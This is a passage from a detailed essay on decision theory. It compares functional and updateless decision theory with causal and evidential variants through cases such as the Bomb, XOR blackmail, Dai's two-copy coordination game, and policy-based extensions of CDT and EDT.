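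Suppose an agent chooses her function's output but then counts only the cases in which the letter arrives. Like an EDT agent, she expects no termites if she pays and termites if she refuses, so she pays. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced "Cheating Death in Damascus", presents XOR blackmail as the problem that shows most precisely where EDT goes wrong. FDT would have no advantage over EDT in this problem if its agents updated in this way.

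But she could also update first and suppose the outputs afterwards. She would then have a new probability of termites, which would be the same for both outputs because termites don't depend on her function, so she would refuse. The order matters because whether she gets the letter depends on the output she is supposing. For a CDT agent, the order makes no difference, because her act comes too late to affect what she has seen. So once outputs replace acts, "she updates on the letter" can describe either procedure.

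### A blackmailer who makes a mistake

Seeing the full box or reaching the city is good news for an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an agent who gets bad news because a predictor has misjudged her. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

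Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. By the prior, the FDT agent's expected cost is $1,000 if she pays and $900 (0.0009 × $1,000,000) if she refuses, so she refuses. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%. If the demand arrives anyway, she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say she still refuses, even though paying would cost only $1,000.

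This is the paper's clearest evidence for the updateless reading. The agent has learned that she is in one of the rare bad cases, but she gives that case no more weight than it had before.

### The Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an extreme example of the same feature. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes Left she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

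A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out whether she would choose the Left or Right box. The predictor put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor, who erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, wrote a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

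CDT and EDT agents take Right. To see why an updateless agent takes Left, let D be the cost of the death in dollars, and suppose that the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

1. If her function returns "Right" on seeing a bomb, the simulation almost certainly chooses Right. The predictor plants the bomb, and the agent pays $100 to avoid it.
2. If it returns "Left", the simulation almost certainly chooses Left. There is then no bomb, and the agent takes Left for nothing.
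3. The second output leads to her death only if the predictor errs, so its expected cost is D divided by a trillion trillion.

By the prior, "Left" is better if D is less than $100 trillion trillion. Once the agent updates on the bomb, "Left" is better only if D is less than $100.

MacAskill thinks this answer is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would do if someone objects that we are never quite certain of anything.

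Demski replies that an agent should choose by the odds that define the problem. An agent who takes Left has a trillion trillion chances of saving $100 for every chance of burning. He compares complaining once the bomb is visible to complaining about a good bet after losing it. He also thinks that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge the agents over everything that can happen along the way. If the problem included only a bomb on the left and a $100 charge on the right, with no predictor, an FDT agent would take Right too.

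The comparison with betting has a weakness, since a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, but the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. An updateless agent has to go through with the bet after seeing the result, and someone who rejects FDT will say that this is her mistake.

Several people in the discussion answered that Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. Someone who follows it will refuse to pay Parfit's driver, since in the city she knows exactly what paying and refusing would bring. The MIRI employee imagined a predictor that offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. When she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. An agent who pays her losses makes 50 cents on average, while one who backs out whenever she loses makes nothing because she is never paid.

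These examples show that people who follow the principle miss out on gains they would like. They don't show that the principle is false, because a causal decision theorist already accepts that being disposed to act irrationally can be beneficial. But they do challenge anyone who would take Right and also pay the driver out of self-interest.

MacAskill also objected to valuing options by the prior. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his prior, he says, he should choose avocado. Demski answered that the agent should be valuing "avocado, on learning that I like hummus", which even by the prior is worse than "hummus, on learning that I like hummus". An updateless agent therefore orders the hummus, for the same reason that it can learn from balls drawn from an urn. MacAskill's complaint that the FDT paper never states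 Demski's standard is harder to answer, and Demski agreed that the paper should have included a simple setting in which the claim that FDT does best is exact.

### What the simulation sees

The argument for Left depends on the simulated agent seeing a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. One commenter considered the case where she sees an empty box instead. The simulated agent then takes Left because it is free, so the predictor plants a bomb only by mistake. What the agent would do on seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb therefore costs her nothing when the predictor is right, so even an updateless agent who sees a bomb takes Right.

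If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real. If she is the kind of agent who takes Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent almost never sees a bomb. She can then take Left for the real agent's sake. But the commenter argued that if she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and her choice doesn't matter if she is simulated, since the simulation is about to end. This kind of selfishness is an indexical value, which UDT doesn't allow.

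Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter replied that she had made no such commitment, so she could still say that Right was rational given her values, and he didn't know how to answer her unless those values were somehow mistaken. So the defence of Left works best for an agent who cares equally about all her copies, and most people probably don't.

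The case also depends heavily on the predictor's tiny error rate. One commenter remarked that anyone who read such a note should think it more likely that she had been misinformed about the predictor than that it had made an error. If the agent values her life at $10 million, Left is better by the prior only if the chance of finding a bomb despite being disposed to take Left is below 1 in 100,000. Few people would be that confident in a stranger's account of a dead predictor. Another commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, since people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The fine makes the case less horrible, but an updateless agent who sees it will still pay $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

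### What the name leaves open

Before saying what "an FDT agent" does in a problem with an observation, a writer has to specify whether P is the agent's prior or its updated beliefs. If the agent updates, the writer must also say whether it does so before or after supposing a different output, as XOR blackmail shows. If it doesn't update, the writer must say what time the prior is from or describe how agents come to face the problem, because an agent whose prior already includes the bomb will take Right.

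The graph G has to show which of the agent's outputs each prediction depends on. In the Bomb case, the answer changes with whether the prediction depends on her output for "bomb" or for "no bomb". Her utilities matter too, because if she is a simulation, she may or may not care what happens to the person being simulated.

With the details Yudkowsky and Soares supply, an FDT agent pays the driver, leaves the visible $1,000 behind and refuses both blackmailers. She also takes the box with the bomb if the simulation saw a bomb. Choosing one output at a time is enough to produce all these answers. A writer still has to say whether FDT means the formula in the paper or the policy version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, because the two can differ when several copies of an agent see different things.

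## Why choose a whole policy?

An agent who chooses one output at a time can do badly when copies of her see different things and need to give different answers. Wei Dai found an example in February 2010 and designed UDT 1.1 to handle it. A UDT 1.1 agent ranks policies instead of single outputs, then does what the best policy prescribes for her observation. Like a UDT 1.0 agent, she values her options by her prior.

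### Two copies with different numbers

In Dai's example, Omega tells the agent that it has just copied her and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees her own number and picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

S is the agent's algorithm, and S(1) is its output on the input "1". A UDT 1.0 agent who sees "1" supposes that S(1) = A and works out what would follow, then does the same for S(1) = B. To do this, she needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2).

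Suppose S(1) = A implies that S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies that S(2) = B. The copies then make the same choice either way, and both get $0.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs seem to be worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and may return A. But the copy who sees "2" reasons the same way and also returns A. Both copies get nothing, and the supposed implication is false because S(1) and S(2) are both A.

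An agent who has no idea what the other copy will do has the same problem. If she thinks S(2) is equally likely to be A or B whatever she does, each output has an expected payoff of $5, and both copies break the tie in favour of A.

They would do better if each tossed a coin. Their answers would then differ half the time, for an average of $5 each. They can't do better than this without using their numbers, because if each independently returns A with probability p, their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

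### Four policies

With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies:

| Policy | On "1" | On "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | A | $0 |
| S₂ | B | B | $0 |
| S₃ | A | B | $10 |
| S₄ | B | A | $10 |

A UDT 1.1 agent first compares the four policies without using her number. S₃ and S₄ tie for best, so she chooses S₃, which comes first in her list. She then applies it to her number. The copy who sees "1" returns A, the copy who sees "2" returns B, and each gets $10.

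This works only if both copies break the tie the same way. If copy 1 chose S₃ and copy 2 chose S₄, both would return A. If each tossed a separate coin to choose between S₃ and S₄, they would be back to $5 on average. Any fixed rule will do, such as alphabetical order, as long as it ignores the copy's number. Copies with the same code automatically share such a rule, because they choose a policy before they use their numbers, which are the only difference between them.

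UDT 1.0 could succeed with a tie-breaker that did use the number, such as returning A on odd numbers and B on even ones. But an agent with this tie-breaker would lose money in a game where the copies had to match, so her designer would need to know in advance which game she would play.

### What the formula returns

For UDT 1.1, McAllister replaces the mathematical intuition M(X, Y, E) with M(f, E), the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm followed f, a mapping from all possible inputs to outputs. The expected utility of a mapping is

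EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility. When she receives an input X, she returns f*(X).

It is easy to lose track of what is being maximised, because the agent ends up producing a single output under either theory. In UDT 1.1, the argmax returns a policy, and the agent then applies that policy to her input:

UDT1.1(X) = [argmax over f of EU(f)](X)

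X is outside the brackets because the comparison doesn't use it. The agent can find f* before she receives any input, and if she remembers it, she never has to calculate an expected utility again. A UDT 1.0 agent has to do a new calculation for each input.

We can write the policy version of FDT in the same way, with π for a policy:

FDT(P, G, x) = [argmax over π of E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π))](x)

In the version that chooses single outputs, the two numbered copies have separate nodes, FDT(P, G, 1) and FDT(P, G, 2), and the agent intervenes on only one of them. She has to work out from her graph what this implies about the other. In the policy version, she intervenes on the whole function, which fixes both answers at once.

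A single policy can also cover a long series of choices, because the agent's memories are part of her input at each stage.

The third shift makes no difference in most of the problems discussed so far. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, an agent who sees that box B is full does best to take only that box, whatever she would do if it were empty. In Dai's game, by contrast, A is the right output on "1" if the other copy returns B, but the wrong one if she returns A.

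### Is this a bug in UDT 1.0?

Dai described the problem as a bug, but Tyrrell McAllister argued in a discussion with Dai and Vladimir Nesov that a UDT 1.0 agent can win the game if she has the right mathematical intuition. Dai had never specified how the intuition works, so McAllister wrote one for this game:

| | If she returns A | If she returns B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | the other returns B, so $10 each | the other returns B, so $0 |
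| Copy 2 expects | the other returns A, so $0 | the other returns A, so $10 each |

Copy 1 therefore returns A and copy 2 returns B. Each is right about what the other does, and neither has to compare whole policies.

Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had chosen an intuition that "proves" the answer he already believed to be correct. In the same way, one could show that some UDT 1.0 agent makes the best choice in any problem, or that some other one makes the worst. Nesov thought the mathematical intuition should be a general algorithm that works out what follows from each output, rather than a set of conclusions filled in by hand for a particular game.

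McAllister replied with three conditions that don't mention which outcome is best:

- The agent is certain what would follow from each output.
- She gets the utility she expects from the output she returns.
- She is right about what would have happened if someone had changed one copy's output and left the other copy alone.

He checked the possible intuitions case by case and found that only two satisfy all three conditions. Under one the copies follow S₃, and under the other they follow S₄, so they win either way.

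This result is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the game. The conditions in effect require each copy's output to be the best reply to what the other copy actually returns, which makes the pair of outputs a Nash equilibrium. Dai's game has two equilibria in which the copies return definite answers, and both pay $10. In a game that also has a bad equilibrium, the same conditions would allow an intuition that leads the copies to it. McAllister wasn't optimistic that the conditions would work in general.

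Nesov also questioned the first condition. Nothing in the problem favours S₃ over S₄, so he didn't see how the agent could be certain which one the copies would follow.

But Nesov didn't accept Dai's argument either, because he thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. Only one of S(1) = A and S(1) = B is true, and the other is logically impossible, so what seems to follow from one need not mirror what seems to follow from the other. "1" and "2" are also different inputs, and an agent with limited computing power might arrive at slightly different probabilities for them, which would perhaps be enough to break the tie. Dai replied that he saw nothing in UDT 1.0 that would treat the two cases differently. Even if something did, it would have to push the two copies towards opposite answers, and an accidental difference could just as easily push them towards the same one.

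Some readers responded to Dai's post by explaining how they would win the game. Dai replied that they were missing the point, because the game is easy and he wanted to know whether an agent could win it by considering only the logical correlations between copies of herself. Nesov later acknowledged the difficulty, writing that it is clear how an agent who hasn't yet seen her number can control what both copies do, but far from clear how a copy who has seen one number can control a copy who has seen the other.

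So an agent can follow UDT 1.0 and win this game, but the theory doesn't specify how to build such an agent. UDT 1.1 also relies on an unspecified mathematical intuition, but in this game that intuition has much less to work out. The agent only has to see that the copies will give different answers if her algorithm returns A on "1" and B on "2".

### Policies as equilibria

We can also think of the agent as several players in a game, one for each observation she might make, who all have the same utility function. Alexander Appel uses this picture in *UDT1.01* (2024). In a UDT 1.0 agent, he writes, each player acts as if her choice were independent of the others' choices. The players can then end up in a local optimum, where no player can improve the result by changing her move alone, but several could by changing their moves together. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for the global optimum, the best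 combination of moves.

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, pointed out in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that a global optimum is always an equilibrium when the players share a utility function. If one player could do better by changing her move alone, everyone would do better, so the original combination couldn't have been the best. Slepnev concluded that an agent can use UDT unilaterally, without assuming that the other players use it. That conclusion seems too strong when several policies are equally good. In Dai's game, for example, a copy who follows S₃ gets nothing if the other copy follows S₄.

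Long before he developed UDT, Dai noticed that not every equilibrium is a global optimum. In *SSA and game theory* (2002), he imagined two copies of a person, A and B, who each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are. The person wins a good television if A chooses 1 and a worse one if A chooses 2. She also wins a stereo if B chooses 1 and a good television if B chooses 2. She prefers a good television and a stereo to two televisions.

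Suppose her utilities are 10 for a good television and a stereo, 7 for two good televisions, 6 for a good television and a worse one, and 4 for a worse television and a stereo. She gets 10 if both copies choose option 1 and 6 if both choose option 2. But a copy who expects the other to choose option 2 has no reason to switch to option 1. Switching gives two good televisions (7) if she is A, and a worse television and a stereo (4) if she is B. The average is 5.5, which is less than 6. Dai answered in 2002 that the copies could agree on option 1 in advance, or coordinate on it implicitly.

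A UDT 1.0 agent avoids the bad equilibrium in this game because both copies have the same input. One output settles what both do, so she compares 10 with 6 and chooses option 1. Slepnev said UDT 1.0 is also enough in a similar game, where Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons.

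But suppose Alice and Bob are copies who see different numbers, as in Dai's game, so they now have separate outputs. If Alice treats Bob's choice as independent of hers and thinks he will press button 1 with probability p, pressing button 1 is worth 100p to her and pressing button 2 is worth 200(1 − p). She presses button 1 if p is above 2/3. If Bob has the same expectation about her, they both press button 1, are right about each other, and get $100 each. McAllister's conditions allow this outcome. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly and chooses the one that pays $200.

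### The game of following instructions

Slepnev proposed another game to show why UDT 1.1 is needed. Alice and Bob each have two buttons, and an experimenter tells each of them which one to press. The instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, they win $500 each. If only one obeys, they win $100 each, and if neither does, they get nothing.

Another commenter was puzzled by this example, because obeying seems better for each player whatever the other does. If Bob obeys, Alice gets $500 by obeying and $100 by disobeying. If Bob disobeys, she gets $100 by obeying and nothing by disobeying.

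Slepnev explained that he meant agents who choose by searching for proofs. A UDT 1.0 agent of this kind looks for a proof that if every copy who sees her observation takes a certain action, the result will have a certain utility. Alice can't easily prove this about obeying, because her winnings also depend on Bob, who may have received a different instruction. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for proofs about whole policies, and can easily prove that if everyone does as they are told, everyone gets $500.

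An agent who uses probabilities doesn't need such a proof. Let r be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice obeys, and s the probability that he obeys if she disobeys. Then:

- Obeying is worth 500r + 100(1 − r) = 100 + 400r
- Disobeying is worth 100s

Since s can't be more than 1, disobeying is never worth more than $100, and obeying is never worth less than $100. The two are equal only if r is 0 and s is 1, which means Alice is certain that Bob will do the opposite of what she does. A UDT 1.0 agent who uses probabilities would therefore fail here only if she had this strange belief and broke the tie by disobeying.

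Slepnev accepted that the difference between the theories might become fuzzier once mathematical intuition replaced proofs. The same happens in his variant of Dai's game, where both copies prefer one way of differing to the other. Suppose S₃ pays $12 and S₄ still pays $10. An agent searching for proofs is still stuck, even though the policies are no longer tied. But if each copy thinks the other is equally likely to return A or B, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, while copy 2 values B at $6 and A at $5. They return different answers and get $12 each. Slepnev's games are therefore weaker evidence against Dai's original formula than Dai's own game is.

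### How many policies are there?

The main drawback of choosing policies is that their number grows quickly. An agent with |A| actions and |X| possible observations has |A| to the power |X| policies. If she receives ten signals that can each be on or off, she has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible observations. With two actions, she has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with 309 digits, while a UDT 1.0 agent in the same position compares only two outputs.

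Appel works out how much computation it takes to choose a policy for an agent who receives a series of observations. If there are |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, there are about |O|ⁿ histories in which she may have to act, and so about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. The time needed to check them all is doubly exponential in n. If the environment can respond to the agent's entire policy, even describing the environment takes a doubly exponential amount of data, because each policy can have its own consequences. If there is no limit to how much the agent might remember, there are infinitely many policies.

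No search method can safely skip policies in general. Appel points out that for any policy, there could be an environment that rewards the agent only if she follows that exact policy in every conceivable situation, so any policy she skips may be the only one that wins. He argues that this is why research on UDT stalled, and that progress requires assumptions about which environments the agent might face.

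The agent could save time by choosing a policy after only a little thought, but she might then choose a bad one. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses this risk in connection with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and becomes more reliable with more computing time. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of the agent's early beliefs. To avoid a bad choice, she would at least need early beliefs good enough for her to realise how poor they are and put off choosing a policy.

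### When is one output at a time enough?

Choosing outputs one at a time gives the best policy if the effect of each output doesn't depend on the others. Appel expresses this condition with *affine* functions, which are linear functions plus a constant. To maximise a sum f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z), we can choose the best x, y and z separately. The commuter with the umbrella can decide what to do on each forecast separately for the same reason.

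In Dai's game, let p be the probability that copy 1 returns A and q the probability that copy 2 does. If they choose independently, each copy's expected winnings are

10p + 10q − 20pq

Because of the term containing pq, the effect of raising p depends on q. As p increases, the total changes at a rate of 10 − 20q, so raising p helps if q is below 1/2 and hurts if q is above 1/2. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent who pays with probability p has an expected balance of $100 + $4,950p, assuming Omega predicts "pay" with the same probability. Raising p therefore always helps, and the balance doesn't depend on any other output.

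The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Slepnev's game of following instructions, the expected winnings are 100p + 100q + 300pq, where p and q are the players' probabilities of obeying. The 300pq term makes each player's obedience more valuable when the other is more likely to obey, but obeying always raises the expected winnings.

Appel first considers environments he calls *locally affine*, where the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's policy. They take only an exponential amount of data to describe, because it is enough to record how a change in what the agent does in one situation affects what she observes in another. But he shows that local affineness doesn't guarantee that UDT 1.0 is optimal.

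His counterexample is the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if she fights while the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that it is prepared equals the probability p that she fights. Both probabilities change in a straight line as p changes, but her expected utility multiplies them together:

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

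This is largest when p is 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Outputs chosen one at a time would be optimal only if expected utility itself were affine.

Appel therefore proposes something weaker than choosing the best policy. The agent starts with an estimate of her overall policy and asks whether doing slightly more of some action would raise her expected utility. In the Surprise Game, fighting more often raises it if her probability of fighting is below 1/4 and lowers it if that probability is above 1/4. In the simplest version of his proposal, she takes whichever action this calculation favours, so she fights if she thinks her probability of fighting is below 1/4 and otherwise takes the safe reward. If she learns to predict herself well, her estimate should settle near 1/4, and she should fight about a quarter of the time.

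This method should lead to a local optimum, and Appel expects it to work well in practice because policies can vary in so many ways that the agent is unlikely to get stuck at a bad one. He doesn't prove this. In Dai's game, gradual improvement can still get stuck if the agent starts with the same estimate for both copies. If p and q are both 0.4, she should keep raising both until they reach 1/2, where the copies do no better than if they tossed coins. If she starts with p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, she should raise p and lower q, which eventually leads to S₃ and $10 for each copy.

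Appel also asks whether an updateless agent will be stuck forever with commitments she made when she knew very little. He measures the *influence* of one situation on another by how much the agent's action in the first changes the probability of what she observes in the second. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying in the city raises the agent's chance of getting a ride from 1% to 99%, so the influence is 0.98.

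As a rough guide, an agent can focus on making her current situation go well if her probability of reaching it was much larger than the influence her action there has on how things began. If the influence is larger, her choice will mostly depend on what others have predicted about her. Appel would like the fraction of occasions when she defers to her early self to shrink towards zero over time. This can't happen in an environment that punishes her for any departure from a set policy, because every action there has a large influence on the start.

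He finds that such environments are impossible if the affine functions give probabilities between 0 and 1 whatever policy the agent follows. This limits the total influence on any one situation, and the agent should expect to defer to her past self at most about once. But in histories that she considered very improbable, she might keep deferring forever.

### Agents with different code and different goals

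Dai described UDT 1.1 as a straightforward fix only when every agent has the same source code and the same preferences. If the other player runs a different program, an agent who chooses her own policy doesn't also choose the other player's. Even if both look for the best joint plan, they may break ties differently.

Different preferences are a more serious problem. Dai later considered two agents who are identical except for their preferences. Each chooses C or D, and neither can randomise. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

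| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Agent plays D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The two players need to choose differently, as in the two-copy game, but each would rather be the one who plays D. If each finds the joint plan that is best by her own utilities and plays her part in it, both play D and get nothing. Dai could not find a principled way for them to settle on one of the good outcomes.

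He concluded from the two-copy game that if agents who want the same thing can't always reach a good outcome by considering logical correlations, it may be impossible to derive a "good and fair" outcome this way for agents who want different things. He suggested first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, then working out how to get them to join. Slepnev thought game theory could be extended to cases where some group of players can jointly secure the highest possible expected utility for each of its members, but said UDT doesn't support this kind of decision-making. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists games with several agents as one of the ways UDT has failed to generalise.

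Merging preferences wouldn't settle Dai's example by itself. If the agents add their payoffs together, both good outcomes total 9, so the agents still need a rule for deciding who gets the 5.

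## Can causal and evidential decision theory choose policies too?

A UDT 1.1 agent ranks policies, evaluates them using her prior and works out what would follow logically from each. An agent can have some of these features without the others. For example, she can rank policies while still updating on what she sees, or use her prior but consider only what her choice causes. Several philosophers and computer scientists have developed such theories, which help to separate what an agent gains by choosing policies from what she gains by recognising logical dependence.

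### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the two theories to agents who act repeatedly. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation with a utility attached. A hidden state, such as an infection or the content of a closed box, may influence her actions and her percepts. Her model μ of the environment includes probabilities for her own actions.

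Write h for the history so far, a for the next action, e for the next percept, u(e) for its utility and π for her policy. EDT then has two natural extensions and CDT has one:

- Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, rest of π) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Causal: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after the percept e, and it is zero once the agent's fixed lifetime is over. Under all three rules, the agent adopts a policy that prescribes the highest-valued action at every step. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats what it would do later as evidence.

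The two evidential agents disagree in a version of the smoking lesion problem that involves toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that makes people want to pet cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. She can see a doctor, who will cure her if necessary, but the visit lowers her utility by 4. If she stays at home, she will certainly meet a kitten if she is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if she is infected. Illness lowers her utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. In her model, infected people pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time.

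Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten, because petting it would be bad news. If an agent meets a kitten and leaves it alone, her chance of being infected is only 1/21, so her expected loss from then on is 10/21. The agents differ over the doctor.

1. The action-evidential agent learns nothing about her health from staying at home. She has a 2/5 chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten, so staying at home is worth 2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. She sees the doctor.
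2. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that she wouldn't pet a kitten. This lowers the 2/5 to 10/31, so staying at home is worth 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21), or about −3.5. She doesn't see the doctor.

The second result depends on a detail of the model. To condition on a policy, Everitt and colleagues keep every history in which the agent's actions match it. An infected agent who never meets a kitten can't break a policy of leaving kittens alone, but their calculation still gives her a second action, which has no consequences, and a probability of only 1/2 that this action matches her policy. This halves the weight of the histories in which she falls ill without meeting a kitten. Without this extra action, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. So conditioning on histories that match a policy is not quite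 the same as conditioning on what kind of agent one is.

### Why CDT has only one version

For a causal agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that

μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(π(h)))

The probability of the next percept is the same whether she intervenes on her whole policy or only on her next action. Her later actions come too late to cause that percept. They also can't be evidence about the hidden state, because she intervenes on them.

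The proof treats a policy as a series of acts. A causal agent may do better if she can change something that a predictor will examine. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, she can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for two-boxing. If she can sign before the prediction, she signs and then one-boxes, expecting a net $700,000. She expects $501,000 from two-boxing without the contract, since she thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty. Both evidential agents expect to one-box without the contract, for $990,000, so they don't sign. If the predictor has already made the prediction, the causal agent doesn't sign either.

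A causal agent's choices also depend on which uncertainties the modeller puts in the hidden state. If the modeller treats everything uncertain as chance and leaves only one possible hidden state, the causal agent makes the same choices as an action-evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

### Choosing a policy while still updating

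Ranking policies doesn't make an agent updateless. Suppose a policy-evidential agent may look inside box B before choosing in Newcomb's problem. At the start, she expects $990,000 from looking and then one-boxing whatever she sees. But once she had looked, she would take both boxes, as any EDT agent would after seeing inside. Her theory's definition excludes policies she would later abandon, so she chooses not to look. If she valued policies by her prior and then kept to the best one, she could look and still one-box.

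An agent can also be updateless without ranking policies, as in UDT 1.0. So she can make either the second or the third shift without the other. She can make either or both whatever kind of dependence she uses, although the kind affects how much she gains from them.

### Before and after the prediction

Suppose a causal agent is choosing a policy for counterfactual mugging, where she can lose $100 on heads or gain $10,000 on tails. She assigns heads and tails equal probability. Let q be her probability that a perfectly reliable Omega has already predicted "pay". In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, let p be her probability that box B is already full.

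| Policy | Value if she chooses before the prediction | Value if she chooses after it |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $1,000,000p |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $5,000q − $50 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | $5,000q |

If she chooses her policy before the prediction, it is one of the prediction's causes, so she one-boxes and pays, provided that she will carry it out. If she chooses afterwards, she thinks neither policy can affect the prediction, so she two-boxes and refuses, even though she ranks policies and values them by her prior.

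An evidential agent who evaluates policies using her prior pays Omega in both cases, because her policy is evidence about the prediction. So paying requires some dependence between the agent's choice and a prediction someone has already made, but that dependence needn't be logical.

A causal agent can even lose money because it can choose a policy after the prediction. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adapts an example from Arif Ahmed. A predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and the other box is empty. The agent can one-box, two-box or let a fair coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. Before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25.

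| Plan | Payoff if predicted to one-box | Payoff if predicted to two-box | Value if she chooses before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, "accurate" | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, "accurate" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |
| Coin, "accurate" | $75 | −$25 | $25 |
| Coin, "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 | $75 |

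A causal agent who chooses a plan before the prediction picks the first row and gets $125. If she chooses after the prediction, she can't settle on that row. If she intended to one-box, she would believe that the box is full, and then taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" would look better, at $175. The only plan that still looks best once she has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", which is worth $75.

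But if she makes the two choices separately, Schwarz thinks she should one-box and then bet "accurate", which gets her $125. She no longer tries for the plan worth $175, because she knows she won't bet "inaccurate" later. So being able to choose a whole plan leaves her $50 worse off.

### Philosophers' rules for choosing plans

Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice* in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start of a series of choices and then carries it out, even when she would otherwise prefer to do something else. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will want later and considers only plans that she would follow. Resolute choice is a view about keeping to plans, so an agent can combine it with either causal or evidential dependence. But an agent who first hears of a problem after the prediction has no earlier plan to keep to, so she can't use resolute choice to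 decide what to do.

Christopher Meacham's *cohesive* decision theory does cover that case. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, explains that Meacham regretted that an agent's choices could differ from those she would have bound herself to make. A cohesive agent ranks strategies that prescribe an act for every possible decision problem. The value of a strategy π is

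EU(π) = Σᵢ P(ICᵢ) · Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) · U(o)

Each ICᵢ is a candidate for the agent's initial probabilities, the ones she should have had before any evidence. P(ICᵢ) is her current probability that ICᵢ is correct. Meacham deliberately left the colon ambiguous, so it can stand for causal or evidential dependence. On the evidential reading, the agent pays Omega even if she has never planned for such a game.

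Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 version of CDT supports one-boxing without initial probabilities. In his graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision is a common cause of her act and the prediction. She uses a reduced graph, which leaves out the decision and has an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow stands in for the common cause, and Spohn denied that it represents backward causation. An agent who uses it to rank her acts takes one box.

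Barnett reached a similar theory independently and called it policy-based causal decision theory. The value of an act a in a decision problem D is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(POLICY = π_D,a)) · U(o)

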